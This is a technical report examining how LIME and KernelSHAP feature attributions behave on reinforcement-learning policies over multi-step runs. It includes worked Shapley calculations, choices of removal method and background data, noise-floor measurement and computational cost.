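# Testing whether LIME and SHAP explain decisions made over many steps

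## Feature attribution for a model that decides in steps

A machine-learning model takes a list of values, called features, and returns an output, such as the probability that a patient has the flu or a command to a robot's wheels. A feature attribution explains that output with a list of scores, one per feature, for how much each contributed. People mostly want attributions for neural networks, whose behaviour depends on so many internal parameters that inspecting them one by one explains very little.

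Two methods account for much of the practice. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, and a year later Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP. Both work from outside the model: the user changes some inputs, records the output, and converts the results into scores. That makes them usable on any model that someone can run. By January 2025 more than 21,000 papers had cited the LIME paper, by the count of Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*

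Feature attribution can reveal that a classifier relies on a quirk of its dataset, even when its accuracy is high. Ribeiro and colleagues found this with a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME gave high scores to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

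That is a single prediction about a single document, but researchers now also apply LIME and SHAP to systems that act repeatedly, where each action changes what the system faces next. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on explaining agents that learn by trial and error, including some that adopted LIME and SHAP from work on classifiers. Understanding what might go wrong in this new setting requires knowing how LIME and SHAP compute their scores.

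### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is based on the idea that a complicated function may be roughly linear near a given input. The procedure has four steps.

1. Perturb. Make many altered copies of the input $x$. For each copy, a string $z'$ of ones and zeros records which features keep their value (1) and which get a replacement (0).
2. Query. Run the model $f$ on every copy.
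3. Weight by closeness. Give each copy the weight $\pi(z') = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original and $\sigma$ is a width that the user sets.
4. Fit. Find the linear model $g(z') = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z'_i$ that minimises the weighted squared error $\sum \pi(z')\,(f(z) - g(z'))^2$, where $z$ is the altered copy itself. The coefficients $w_i$ are the scores.

If $D$ is the Euclidean distance between strings of ones and zeros, $D^2$ is the number of replaced features. With $\sigma = 1$, a copy with one replacement has weight 0.37 and a copy with three has weight 0.05. For a classifier, $f$ is either the probability of the class being explained, or 1 for that class and 0 for the rest. To keep the result readable, Ribeiro and colleagues first select a few features and fit coefficients only for those.

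How a feature is replaced depends on the data. Part of an image might be covered with a grey patch, and a word in a text might be deleted. Controllers mostly take numbers, and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes in detail how the default software replaces those. The software divides the range of each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. To make a copy, it picks a bin at random for each feature and then draws a value inside that bin. The feature counts as kept if the new value is in the same bin as the original. The score therefore applies to a statement like "feature 3 lies between 1.5 and 7.8", not to the exact number.

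Garreau and von Luxburg prove that if the model is linear, this version of LIME gives scores proportional to its coefficients, and that features the model ignores get a score of zero apart from sampling noise. They also prove that the scores depend only on which bins the input falls into. The scores therefore stay the same while the input drifts within a bin, but can change completely when it crosses an edge. In a plot of LIME scores over a run, a score could jump even though the controller's behaviour had hardly changed.

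Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged a more basic limit of their own method, which is that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the copies and showing the result to the user. Knab and colleagues also list instability as a known problem, since repeating the procedure on the same input can produce different scores.

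### The Shapley value

SHAP starts from a question in game theory about how much of a payoff is due to each of the players who cooperated to earn it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed an answer in 1953, which he later described in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In feature attribution, the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output.

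Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features. A coalition $S$ is a subset of them that counts as present, at their actual values, and $v(S)$ is the output one would expect knowing only those. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in expected output when feature $i$ joins $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So the formula averages the change from adding $i$ over every order in which the features can be revealed one at a time. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for joining the empty coalition, 1/6 for joining each of the two single features, and 1/3 for joining the other two together.

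This formula is attractive because it is the only one with all four of the classical properties listed in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026). The scores add up to the difference between $v(N)$ and $v(\emptyset)$ (efficiency). Interchangeable features get equal scores (symmetry), and a feature that never changes the value gets zero (dummy). The scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each game (linearity).

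But the uniqueness holds only for a given $v$, and the axioms don't determine which $v$ to use. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so each absent feature needs a substitute value. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish three common choices. A marginal value function draws the absent features from a reference distribution without regard to the present ones. A conditional one draws them from cases that match the present ones. The third uses one fixed reference point, such as all zeros. The first two agree if the features are independent and otherwise generally produce different Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional version, then assume independence to make it computable. The SHAP library fills in absent features from background data, a sample of inputs that the user supplies.

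### KernelSHAP

An exact calculation needs $v$ for all $2^d$ coalitions: eight for three features, more than a billion for thirty. KernelSHAP, the variant of SHAP that works on any model, gets around this with a regression. Abraham Charnes and co-workers proved in 1988, as Fumagalli and colleagues recount, that the Shapley values are the coefficients of a particular weighted linear fit to $v$. Lundberg and Lee arrived at a version of the result from the other side, by asking which weights would make LIME's regression return Shapley values. Their answer is

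$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the fit has to match the model exactly at those two points. The procedure is then close to LIME's. It samples coalitions, fills in the absent features from the background data, runs the model, and solves the weighted regression. As the sample approaches all $2^d$ coalitions, the estimates approach the exact Shapley values.

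LIME and KernelSHAP differ in how they weight coalitions of features. For a state with eight features, KernelSHAP's Shapley weights give a coalition with one feature present, which shares almost nothing with the original input, the same weight as a coalition with seven and 20 times the weight of a coalition with four. LIME's weights with $\sigma = 1$ give the coalition with seven features about 400 times the weight of the coalition with one, so LIME concentrates on small departures from the input.

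Two defaults in the SHAP library matter for small controllers. The library uses $2d + 2048$ model evaluations per prediction, which is more than the 256 possible coalitions of eight features. Since version 0.47, it also selects only the top ten features, so a state with 27 features has at least 17 scores of zero unless the user changes the setting.

Shapley value estimation for larger models keeps improving. Fumagalli and colleagues show that Shapley values depend only on the differences between each coalition's value and that of its complement, and their estimator uses this to reach the best average rank in their benchmark. This work brings estimates closer to the exact Shapley value, but it doesn't settle whether the exact value is the right quantity to compute. The example below uses exact values to rule out sampling error.

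### Policies, runs and transitions

At each step, a system that acts repeatedly is in a state, which is a list of feature values. A policy is the function, often a neural network, that maps the current state to an action. A run is a sequence of states together with the actions the policy chose in them, so a $k$-step run has $k$ states and $k$ actions. The transition relation specifies which states can follow a given state and action. It may allow several, because the same action in the same state can have different outcomes. Saulières describes the probabilistic counterpart, a transition function that assigns a probability to every possible next state, whereas the relation records only which states are possible.

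A run can be split into $k$ predictions with an attribution computed for each, but these differ from ordinary separate predictions, partly because earlier actions shape later inputs. Standard machine-learning theory assumes that inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain what happens without that assumption when a model learns to copy an expert. If the model errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the states that the expert visits, then over $T$ steps of acting by itself it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes, compared with the $T\epsilon$ expected from independent predictions. At a 1% error rate over 50 steps, that is up to 25 mistakes instead of half a mistake. This can happen because a single error can take the model into states that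 the expert never showed it, where further errors are more likely.

In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues raise the same difficulty for attribution. An agent's data form a sequence, and success depends on a series of good actions.

Features also carry over from one step to the next. In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) write out the transition relations of two navigation tasks. One task uses TurtleBot, a wheeled robot. Its nine inputs are seven lidar readings (distances measured by laser) aimed 30° apart, plus the angle and distance to a target. When the robot turns by 30°, each lidar reading moves to the neighbouring position and one drops off the end. The distance to the target stays the same, and the angle changes by a known amount. Eight of the nine inputs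 after a turn therefore follow from the inputs before it, and only one lidar reading is new. In the other task, GridWorld, an agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid. The target's two coordinates never change, and the agent's own coordinates shift by one cell in the direction of the move.

An attribution method that treats each step separately ignores how earlier steps affect later ones. It scores the lidar reading at step 2 as if that reading could have taken any value, even though the state at step 1 may already have determined it.

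Feature scores for a single action also do not explain how the action serves the agent's long-term objective, as Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*. This criticism concerns what the scores cover. A user who only wants to know which inputs were behind the actions still needs the scores to identify those inputs correctly.

### A two-step example

A very small policy illustrates the difficulties. It has three features, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, each 0 or 1, and two actions, GO and STOP. It chooses GO when $x_1 = 1$ and at least one of $x_2$ and $x_3$ is 1, and STOP otherwise. $x_1$ can be thought of as a switch that enables movement, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ as sensors, either of which can report a clear path.

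From one step to the next, $x_1$ keeps its value, $x_3$ takes the old value of $x_2$, and $x_2$ can become either 0 or 1. This is a small version of the robot's sliding lidar window. The run starts in state (1,1,1) and moves to (1,0,1), and the policy chooses GO both times. Bassan and colleagues use the same two states in their running example, with a different policy and transition rule.

To compute the Shapley values, we count GO as 1 and STOP as 0, and set each absent feature to 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. Then $v(S)$ is the probability of GO when only the features in $S$ have their actual values. With no feature present, all eight states are equally likely and three of them lead to GO, so $v(\emptyset) = 3/8$. We compute $v(S)$ for the other coalitions the same way.

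| Features present | $v$ at step 1, state (1,1,1) | $v$ at step 2, state (1,0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| $x_1$ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| $x_2$ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| $x_3$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

Here is the score of $x_1$ at step 1 in full. Joining the empty coalition, $x_1$ raises the chance of GO from 3/8 to 3/4, a gain of 3/8. Joining $x_2$ alone, it raises the chance from 1/2 to 1, and the same holds for joining $x_3$ alone and for joining both. With the weights for three features,

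$$\phi_1 = \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac38 + \tfrac16\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac16\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac{3+2+2+4}{24} = \tfrac{11}{24}.$$

The same sum for the other features and for the second state completes the attributions.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, state (1,1,1) | 11/24 | 2/24 | 2/24 | 5/8 |
| Step 2, state (1,0,1) | 10/24 | −2/24 | 7/24 | 5/8 |

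Each row adds up to 5/8, the difference between the actual output of 1 and the average output of 3/8.

KernelSHAP's regression returns the same numbers. With three features, all six partial coalitions have the same weight, 1/3. At step 1 the features $x_2$ and $x_3$ are interchangeable, so call the score of each $b$; the scores have to add up to 5/8, which leaves $5/8 - 2b$ for $x_1$. The squared errors over the six coalitions then sum to

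$$(2b - \tfrac14)^2 + 2(\tfrac18 - b)^2 + 2b^2 + (2b - \tfrac18)^2.$$

Its derivative is $24b - 2$, which is zero at $b = 2/24$.

The scores look sensible enough. The switch $x_1$ matters most at both steps. At step 2 the sensor $x_2$ reads 0, which makes GO less likely than average, so $x_2$ gets a negative score. With $x_2$ at 0, GO depends on $x_3$, whose score rises from 2/24 to 7/24.

The scores depend on what "absent" means. If absent features are replaced with a fixed 0, the scores at step 2 become 1/2, 0 and 1/2, so $x_1$ and $x_3$ tie for first place and $x_2$ has no influence, for the same policy in the same state. The uniform choice, on the other hand, includes states that cannot occur on this run. At step 2 it sets an absent $x_1$ or $x_3$ to 0 half the time, but after a first state of (1,1,1), the transition relation allows only (1,0,1) and (1,1,1), and $x_1$ and $x_3$ are 1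 in both.

### Do the top-scored features fix the decision?

People usually read an attribution as a list of the reasons for the model's decision, with the main reasons at the top, rather than as a set of averages. Sufficiency is one way to make that reading precise. A set of features is sufficient for a decision if holding them at their actual values guarantees the same decision, whatever values the other features take. For a run, the set may include features from several steps, and holding them fixed must guarantee every action in the run for all values of the other features that the transition relation allows.

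LIME and SHAP do not guarantee that the top-scored features pass such a test. A Shapley value is an average over coalitions, so it can be high even if some setting of the remaining features would flip the decision. The same is true of LIME's coefficients, which summarise a weighted sample of nearby copies of the input. How often the top features pass therefore has to be measured, and Bassan and colleagues found that the pass rate fell to almost zero after the first step.

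In the example, $x_1$ scores 11/24 at step 1 and the other two features score 2/24 each. Is $x_1 = 1$ then enough to force GO? Do the top-scored features determine what the policy did over the two steps together?

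## Computing LIME and SHAP scores along a run

The scores in the two-step example depend on several choices. We explained the probability of GO, gave absent features the values 0 and 1 equally often, and computed the scores exactly, since there were only eight possible states. For a simulated robot with 27 sensor readings, none of these choices is obvious, and each can change which features score highest. Anyone testing the top-scored features has to make these choices first.

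### Action, predicted return or actual return

LIME and SHAP explain a number, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by numerical rewards) has at least three that they could explain. The first is the action it takes, or the probability of that action. The second is the output of its value function, which predicts the return (the total reward still to come). The third is the return it actually earns.

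Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, define what a coalition of features is worth in each case. Write $C$ for the coalition, to keep it apart from the state $s$. Let $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ be the probability that an agent following policy $\pi$ is in state $s'$, given that its state agrees with $s$ on the features in $C$. For an action $a$, the coalition's value is

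$$v_{\text{action}}(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s'),$$

the average probability of $a$ over the states that look the same as $s$ to someone who sees only $C$. For the value function, the average runs over the predicted returns $\hat V^\pi$ instead:

$$v_{\text{value}}(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\hat V^\pi(s').$$

For the actual return, the agent has to act on the reduced information:

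$$v_{\text{return}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_{t+1} \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Bigr].$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward after step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less. Whenever the agent is in state $s$, it picks its action with the probabilities $v_{\text{action}}(C)$. In every other state, it follows its normal policy.

Beechey and colleagues use a grid of four cells to show that the second and third definitions give different scores, though one might expect similar ones. The features are the coordinates $x$ and $y$. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal beyond the upper row adds 10. Going north is the best action in every cell, with a return of 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper row.

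The cell with $x = 1$ and $y = 1$ is in the lower row. If neither coordinate is known, the four cells are equally likely and the average predicted return is 8.5. Learning $y$ narrows the cells to the lower row, where the predicted return is 8, a change of −0.5. If $x$ is already known, the prediction is again 8.5 before learning $y$ and 8 after. The change is −0.5 in both cases, so the Shapley value of $y$ is −0.5. But the agent goes north and earns 8 whether or not it observes $y$. If the Shapley values are computed from the actual return instead, both coordinates get zero.

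The −0.5 explains the prediction well, because the agent is worse off in the lower row, but it doesn't mean that knowing $y$ hurts the agent. The value function predicts outcomes for an agent that acts with full information at every step, so its scores can't measure what would happen if the agent had less.

The same mismatch can hide a feature that matters. In tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, an optimal player always draws, so the value function outputs 0 in every state and all nine squares score 0, including the two whose marks make a block necessary. Researchers still compute scores from value functions. For example, *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes them from the agent's critic, the part that estimates returns.

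A feature's scores for the action and for the return can also differ. Beechey and colleagues imagine a driver who turns left on seeing a road sign and right otherwise, at a junction where both routes are equally short. The sign explains the turn, so it gets a high action score. Its return score is zero because the trip takes equally long without it. In one of their grids, $x$ raised the probability of the best action more than $y$ did, but the two contributed equally to the return because $x$ also raised the probability of the worst action. Return scores can be negative for information that sounds useful. In a taxi task, knowing the destination before picking up the passenger lowered the expected return, since an agent that didn't also know where the passenger was would tend to drive to the wrong place.

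The action is the right output to score if the question is which features fix the decisions in a run. A sufficient set of features has to guarantee the actions, so it may need to include the driver's road sign even though the sign contributes nothing to the return. Ranking features by value or return and then finding that the top ones don't force the action shows little about LIME or SHAP.

How to express the action as a number depends on the task. A motor command is already a number, and a robot with eight motors gets eight sets of scores at every step. If the agent chooses from a list, the usual number is the probability of the chosen action. The action's position in the list doesn't work because averaging positions is meaningless, since action 2 is not the average of actions 1 and 3.

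Another possible target is any pattern of behaviour that a user can express as a number computed from the policy, such as how strongly a robot tends to speed up towards people. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes this and describes how to adapt the return-based Shapley values to it, but does not implement it. Of the papers covered by three surveys, *BXRL* counts 105 that explain single actions, 192 that explain whole policies and only 11 that explain a trajectory. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) applies Shapley values to a whole trajectory, but the players are the actions, so it scores each step's contribution to the outcome and does not show which features led to the action.

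### Approximating the scores of larger agents

Exact scores are hard to compute for a large agent because there are many coalitions and the value of each one is an average over all states. Scores for the return are even harder, because each combination of a state and a coalition defines a slightly different policy to evaluate.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to approximate Shapley values. One network receives states with some features blanked out and learns to output the agent's action probabilities. It cannot distinguish states that differ only in the blanked features, so its best output is the average of the action probabilities over those states, which is $v_{\text{action}}(C)$. Another network is trained on KernelSHAP's weighted regression objective to output the Shapley values of all features at once.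 Once both are trained, explaining a new state takes a single pass through the second network, which makes it practical to score every step of a long run.

In a test on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for both the coalition values and the Shapley values, although errors in one network carried over to the networks trained on its output. Whether 0.01 is small enough depends on the use. On a scale of probabilities, it corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which could change the ranking of the sensors in the two-step example because they scored only 2/24, or 0.08, at step 1.

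The method also ran on Mastermind games with 24 to 36 features. The largest game has at least $2.8 \times 10^{11}$ states. Training took about 1.1 to 1.3 million updates for the first network and 0.7 to 0.8 million for the second, and these numbers grew little as the game got bigger. No one can compute the exact values for games this large, so the method's accuracy on them is unknown. A low training error for the second network shows only that it reproduces the Shapley values implied by the first network, which may itself be wrong.

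Beechey and Şimşek then dropped the first network. During training, they replaced each average with the action probability in one randomly drawn matching state, and relied on the second network to average out the noise. In the small game, this halved total training time and was as accurate as training on exact coalition values.

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, applied SHAP to agents that play from images. They tested agents trained with DQN, PPO and A2C on two Atari games, MsPacman and RoadRunner, and a lunar landing task. For the Atari games, a network first compressed the screen into 16 features. They recorded 1,000 episodes per agent, computed SHAP scores for the visited states, and trained simpler models to imitate the agent. Decision trees matched the returns of the DQN and PPO agents almost exactly in MsPacman and reached 98.9% and 102.7% of those agents' returns in RoadRunner.

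These returns don't test whether the SHAP scores are right, because Qian and colleagues fitted the trees to the recorded states and actions without using the scores. In the landing task, vertical speed had the highest SHAP score for all three agents, which makes sense for a lander that has to control its descent. In both Atari games, the A2C agent took the same action in every recorded state (all 173,506 of them in MsPacman), and its SHAP scores were close to zero. Shapley values should be close to zero when there is no variation to divide among the features, but a bar chart that scales its axis to the data would still show much longer bars for some features than for others.

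When they imitated the RoadRunner agents by predicting the action's number with linear regression and rounding it, the return fell to roughly zero, as one would expect from treating 18 unordered actions as a scale. In the landing task, step-by-step agreement with the DQN agent was a poor guide to the return over a whole run. A decision tree agreed with the agent in 78% of states and a logistic regression in 73%, but the tree earned 45.6% of the agent's return and the regression earned 198.4%.

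### Removing a feature

All of these scores depend on how the calculation treats an absent feature. Papers on reinforcement learning usually call the marginal approach off-manifold removal and the conditional approach on-manifold removal. The manifold is the set of feature combinations that really occur. The marginal approach can produce combinations outside it because it draws absent features without regard to the known ones. Beechey and colleagues use on-manifold removal in their definitions, but they report that the SHAP library offers only off-manifold approximations. LIME also perturbs features without regard to which combinations are possible.

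*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025), a second paper from the same group, describes two self-driving cars at a junction where a sign gives a direction (right) and a distance (10 miles). Both cars turn right when they can read the whole sign. If only the distance is visible, car A picks a direction at random, while car B still turns right. The Shapley values for turning right are 0.5 for the direction and 0 for the distance in car A, but 0.25 for each in car B. The difference in scores comes entirely from what one assumes the cars do when information is missing.

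Real policies don't specify what to do when a feature is missing, so the removal method has to make an assumption. Suppose that "10 miles" appears only with "right". On-manifold removal then makes every car look like B, even one whose network ignores the distance. Off-manifold removal gives an ignored feature a score of exactly zero.

Off-manifold removal treats the features in a state as independent, which they rarely are in a run. Neighbouring lidar readings on a robot, for example, tend to come from the same wall. Drawing each reading independently combines readings from different places and may produce impossible surroundings. The policy still outputs an action for such an input, but nothing in its training made that action sensible. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, point out that this also makes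 the scores easy to manipulate. Someone can get almost any explanation they want by changing a model only on unrealistic inputs, leaving its behaviour on real data intact.

On-manifold removal avoids impossible inputs but requires knowing which states occur with the known features. The simplest estimate averages the model's output over recorded states that match those features exactly, but Yeh and colleagues explain why this fails for continuous data. If every reading in the dataset is unique, any single feature identifies the recorded state, so the first feature to join the coalition accounts for the whole change in output and later ones add nothing. Each feature comes first equally often, so all of them get the same score regardless of the model. With eight features, each would get one eighth of the difference between the action and the average action. Positions, angles and speeds hardly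 ever repeat exactly during a run, so this would affect most robots.

Training a network to fill the gaps, as Beechey and Şimşek do, doesn't necessarily solve this. Yeh and colleagues prove that the network with the lowest squared error on a finite dataset reproduces the exact-match averages, so it has the same flaw. Strong regularisation, which penalises fitting the data too closely, may avoid that. The problem is mild in Mastermind, where states are discrete and partial matches are common. For continuous states, Beechey and Şimşek say that estimating the state distribution is a key difficulty. The alternative, sampling from a model of the conditional distribution, takes 10 to 100 model evaluations per coalition, compared with one for a fixed replacement value.

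A feature's high on-manifold score can also be correct even though the feature fails a formal test of sufficiency. In another of the grids of Beechey and colleagues, the best action is East in state 1 and North everywhere else. They note that in state 1 the $x$ coordinate is enough for the agent to choose East, because the only other state with that $x$ is state 5, which an optimal agent never visits. So $x$ is enough on the manifold, but it is not a sufficient set in the sense of this report, which allows the other features to take any value. With $y$ set as in state 5, the agent goes North.

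Off-manifold removal seems better for comparing scores with such a test, because both the scores and the test then let the remaining features vary freely. On-manifold scores suit someone who wants to know which readings are informative in the situations the agent actually meets, but even on-manifold removal ignores the previous step.

### Where the substitute values come from

For an agent, the natural source of background data is a set of recorded runs. In the two-step example, suppose that every recorded run starts with the switch $x_1$ on, and that $x_2$ and $x_3$ are each 1 half the time, independently. Since $x_1$ never changes during a run, it equals 1 in all the background data, and replacing it with a background value has no effect. The table gives the resulting Shapley values for GO in state (1,0,1).

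| Background data | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight states, equally likely | 10/24 | −2/24 | 7/24 | 15/24 |
| States from runs with the switch on | 0 | −3/24 | 9/24 | 6/24 |
| States that can follow (1,1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The switch's score falls from the highest to zero, although turning the switch off would stop the robot at once. Any set of features that leaves $x_1$ free fails to guarantee GO, so picking the top features from the middle row would give a set that fails. The last row restricts the background to the states that the transition relation allows after step 1. Both of those states lead to GO, so there is no difference in the action to explain. All three rows are calculated correctly, but they compare the action with different alternatives.

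Real controllers have features like this switch. In the GridWorld task, the target's fixed coordinates would score zero if the background data came from a single run. Drawing the background data from many runs with different targets avoids that.

After choosing the source of the background points, the next choice is how many to use. Engelhardt and colleagues tested different numbers on six simulated control tasks, one with a lunar lander and five with jointed robots that have to move forward quickly. They recorded 10 episodes for each trained agent, which gave about 1,700 states for the lander and 10,000 for each robot. They reduced these to 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 1,000 background points, either by random sampling or by k-means clustering, which groups similar states and keeps the centre of each group. With each background they computed KernelSHAP scores for the same 1,000 states, and they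 repeated every run five times. They used the scores from 1,000 background points as the reference and measured the error of the others against it, in standard deviations of the action.

The error fell along a power law in the number of points. The values below follow from the curves that Engelhardt and colleagues fitted.

| Task | Features | Motor commands | Error, 10 sampled | Error, 10 clustered | Error, 100 sampled | Error, 100 clustered |
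|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

With random sampling, the error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ background points, as expected for an average over independent draws. Clustering gives a smaller error at both sizes in every task, and in Swimmer ten cluster centres are about as good as a hundred sampled states. Engelhardt and colleagues were surprised by how little data the larger robots needed. They judged an error acceptable if it was well below the spread of the SHAP values, and five points were enough to achieve this.

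The reference scores come from the same ten episodes and the same off-manifold removal as the scores under test, so the experiment measures only how quickly KernelSHAP's scores converge as the background set grows. A feature that was constant in all ten episodes would score zero at every background size. Five background points may also be too few for ranking features, because an error that is small relative to the overall spread can still swap two features with similar scores. Using a few dozen cluster centres takes little more computation and makes such swaps less likely.

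Clustering suits only continuous readings. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, avoided it because the dataset stored categories as whole numbers. The average of occupation codes 3 and 4, for example, does not correspond to any occupation. A controller whose state includes a mode or a gear has the same problem, so a random sample of real states is safer there.

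### Reading scores over time

An obvious way to present a run is to plot each feature's scores against time. Engelhardt and colleagues did this for about 70 steps of Swimmer, a chain of segments that swims by turning two joints. The sideways speed of the front tip had a large positive score for the first joint until about step 10, then a large negative score until around step 25, when it became positive again. They warn that it is a mistake to conclude from these changes of sign that the feature's role changed.

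SHAP scores have to add up to the difference between the current action and the average action. When the joint command swings from strongly positive to strongly negative, the total swings with it, and so does the score of any feature that accounts for much of the total. If the average command is 0 and a feature accounts for 80% of the command throughout, its score goes from 0.8 to −0.8 when the command goes from 1 to −1, even though the feature matters just as much after the jump as before. Engelhardt and colleagues interpret the Swimmer plot as showing that the tip's speed always makes a large contribution with the same sign as the command.

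Two changes make such plots easier to read. The first is to show the action itself in the top row, as Engelhardt and colleagues do, so that a reader can see which jumps come from the action. The second is to plot each score as a share of the total absolute score, $\phi_j / \sum_i |\phi_i|$, and ignore the sign when judging importance. In the example just given, the absolute share stays level if the other scores flip in proportion.

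Some jumps in LIME plots come from the bins instead. Patel turned binning off with LIME's `discretize_continuous` setting. Each coefficient then describes a slope rather than the effect of being in a bin. Because this changes what the scores mean, the setting should stay the same throughout a plot.

Averaging the absolute scores over a run gives a single importance value per feature. But when Engelhardt and colleagues hid one feature at a time from agents, the loss in performance did not always follow these averages.

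### How much the scores change by themselves

Because LIME and KernelSHAP sample at random, any change in their scores between one step and the next is a mixture of real change and noise. Patel's study shows how to separate them, using a noise floor:

1. Explain the same input several times with different random seeds, leaving the model and all settings alone.
2. For each feature, record the absolute difference in score between every pair of repeats.
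3. Take the median difference as the typical noise and the 95th percentile as the threshold for a large change.
4. Count a change in score between two conditions as real only if it exceeds this noise.

Patel tried this on a single prediction model, a random forest that estimates from 12 features whether someone earns more than $50,000. Patel tested how the score for age is affected if age is rounded to the middle of a wide bracket before it reaches the model. Patel used six versions of the rounding and explained the predictions for 120 people in each. KernelSHAP used 1,500 coalitions and 40 background rows, with three repeats. LIME used 5,000 altered copies, with five repeats.

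Without rounding, the score for age moved by a median of 0.0003 between two runs of KernelSHAP and 0.0022 between two runs of LIME. These figures are in different units, because a SHAP value is a change in probability and a LIME coefficient is a slope. As a share of all the scores for a prediction, the movement was 0.09% for KernelSHAP and 0.44% for LIME, about five times as much. LIME's rankings were also less repeatable, with a median rank correlation between two runs of 0.944, against 0.997 for KernelSHAP.

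The noise floor changed the study's conclusion. Rounding changed the KernelSHAP score for age by 2.4 to 59 times the noise, depending on the version. It also changed LIME's scores, but in four of the six versions the change was no larger than the difference between two LIME runs on identical input. Without the noise floor, the LIME result would have looked similar to the KernelSHAP one. The three highest-scored features typically stayed the same in both methods.

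These figures come from one model and one dataset, so a controller needs its own floor. To measure it for a run, one would repeat the explanation with different seeds at a sample of states along the way, and then ignore any step-to-step change below the floor. Patel used the same seed for the rounded and unrounded versions, so both explanations shared their random draws, whereas the floor compares different seeds. A change below the floor was therefore small relative to the noise, but it could still be real. To make step-to-step changes comparable with the floor, each step should use a new seed.

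When testing the top-scored features, noise matters most at the cut-off. If the test uses three features, the gap between the third and fourth scores should exceed the noise floor. Otherwise, rerunning the attribution could select a different set, and the test result would depend partly on chance.

SHAP scores for a controller with few input features may appear to have no noise. With eight features, the SHAP library's default settings cover every coalition, so a repeat with the same background data returns the same scores. The scores still depend on the choice of background data, so each repeat for such a controller should use a new background sample.

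Repeatable scores can still be wrong. As Patel remarks, a method that always returned the same list of numbers would be perfectly stable. The score of −0.5 for $y$ in the four-cell grid is exact and would be the same every time, but it misleads anyone who reads it as an effect on performance. The built-in quality checks don't establish that the scores are right either. KernelSHAP's scores add up to the right total by construction. LIME reports how well its linear model fits the altered copies, but in Patel's experiment the median fit stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in all conditions, including those in which the scores clearly changed. A noise floor also covers only repeats on one unchanged input. Researchers who study event logs look for a broader kind of stability, in which scores hold steady as the sequence grows.

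### Running costs

Most of KernelSHAP's computation goes into running the model. It evaluates each coalition with every background point, so Patel's settings of 1,500 coalitions and 40 background points require 60,000 evaluations per prediction, compared with 5,000 for LIME. For Ant's 27 features, the library defaults to 2,102 coalitions, which would take 2.1 million evaluations per state with 1,000 background points and about 42,000 with 20.

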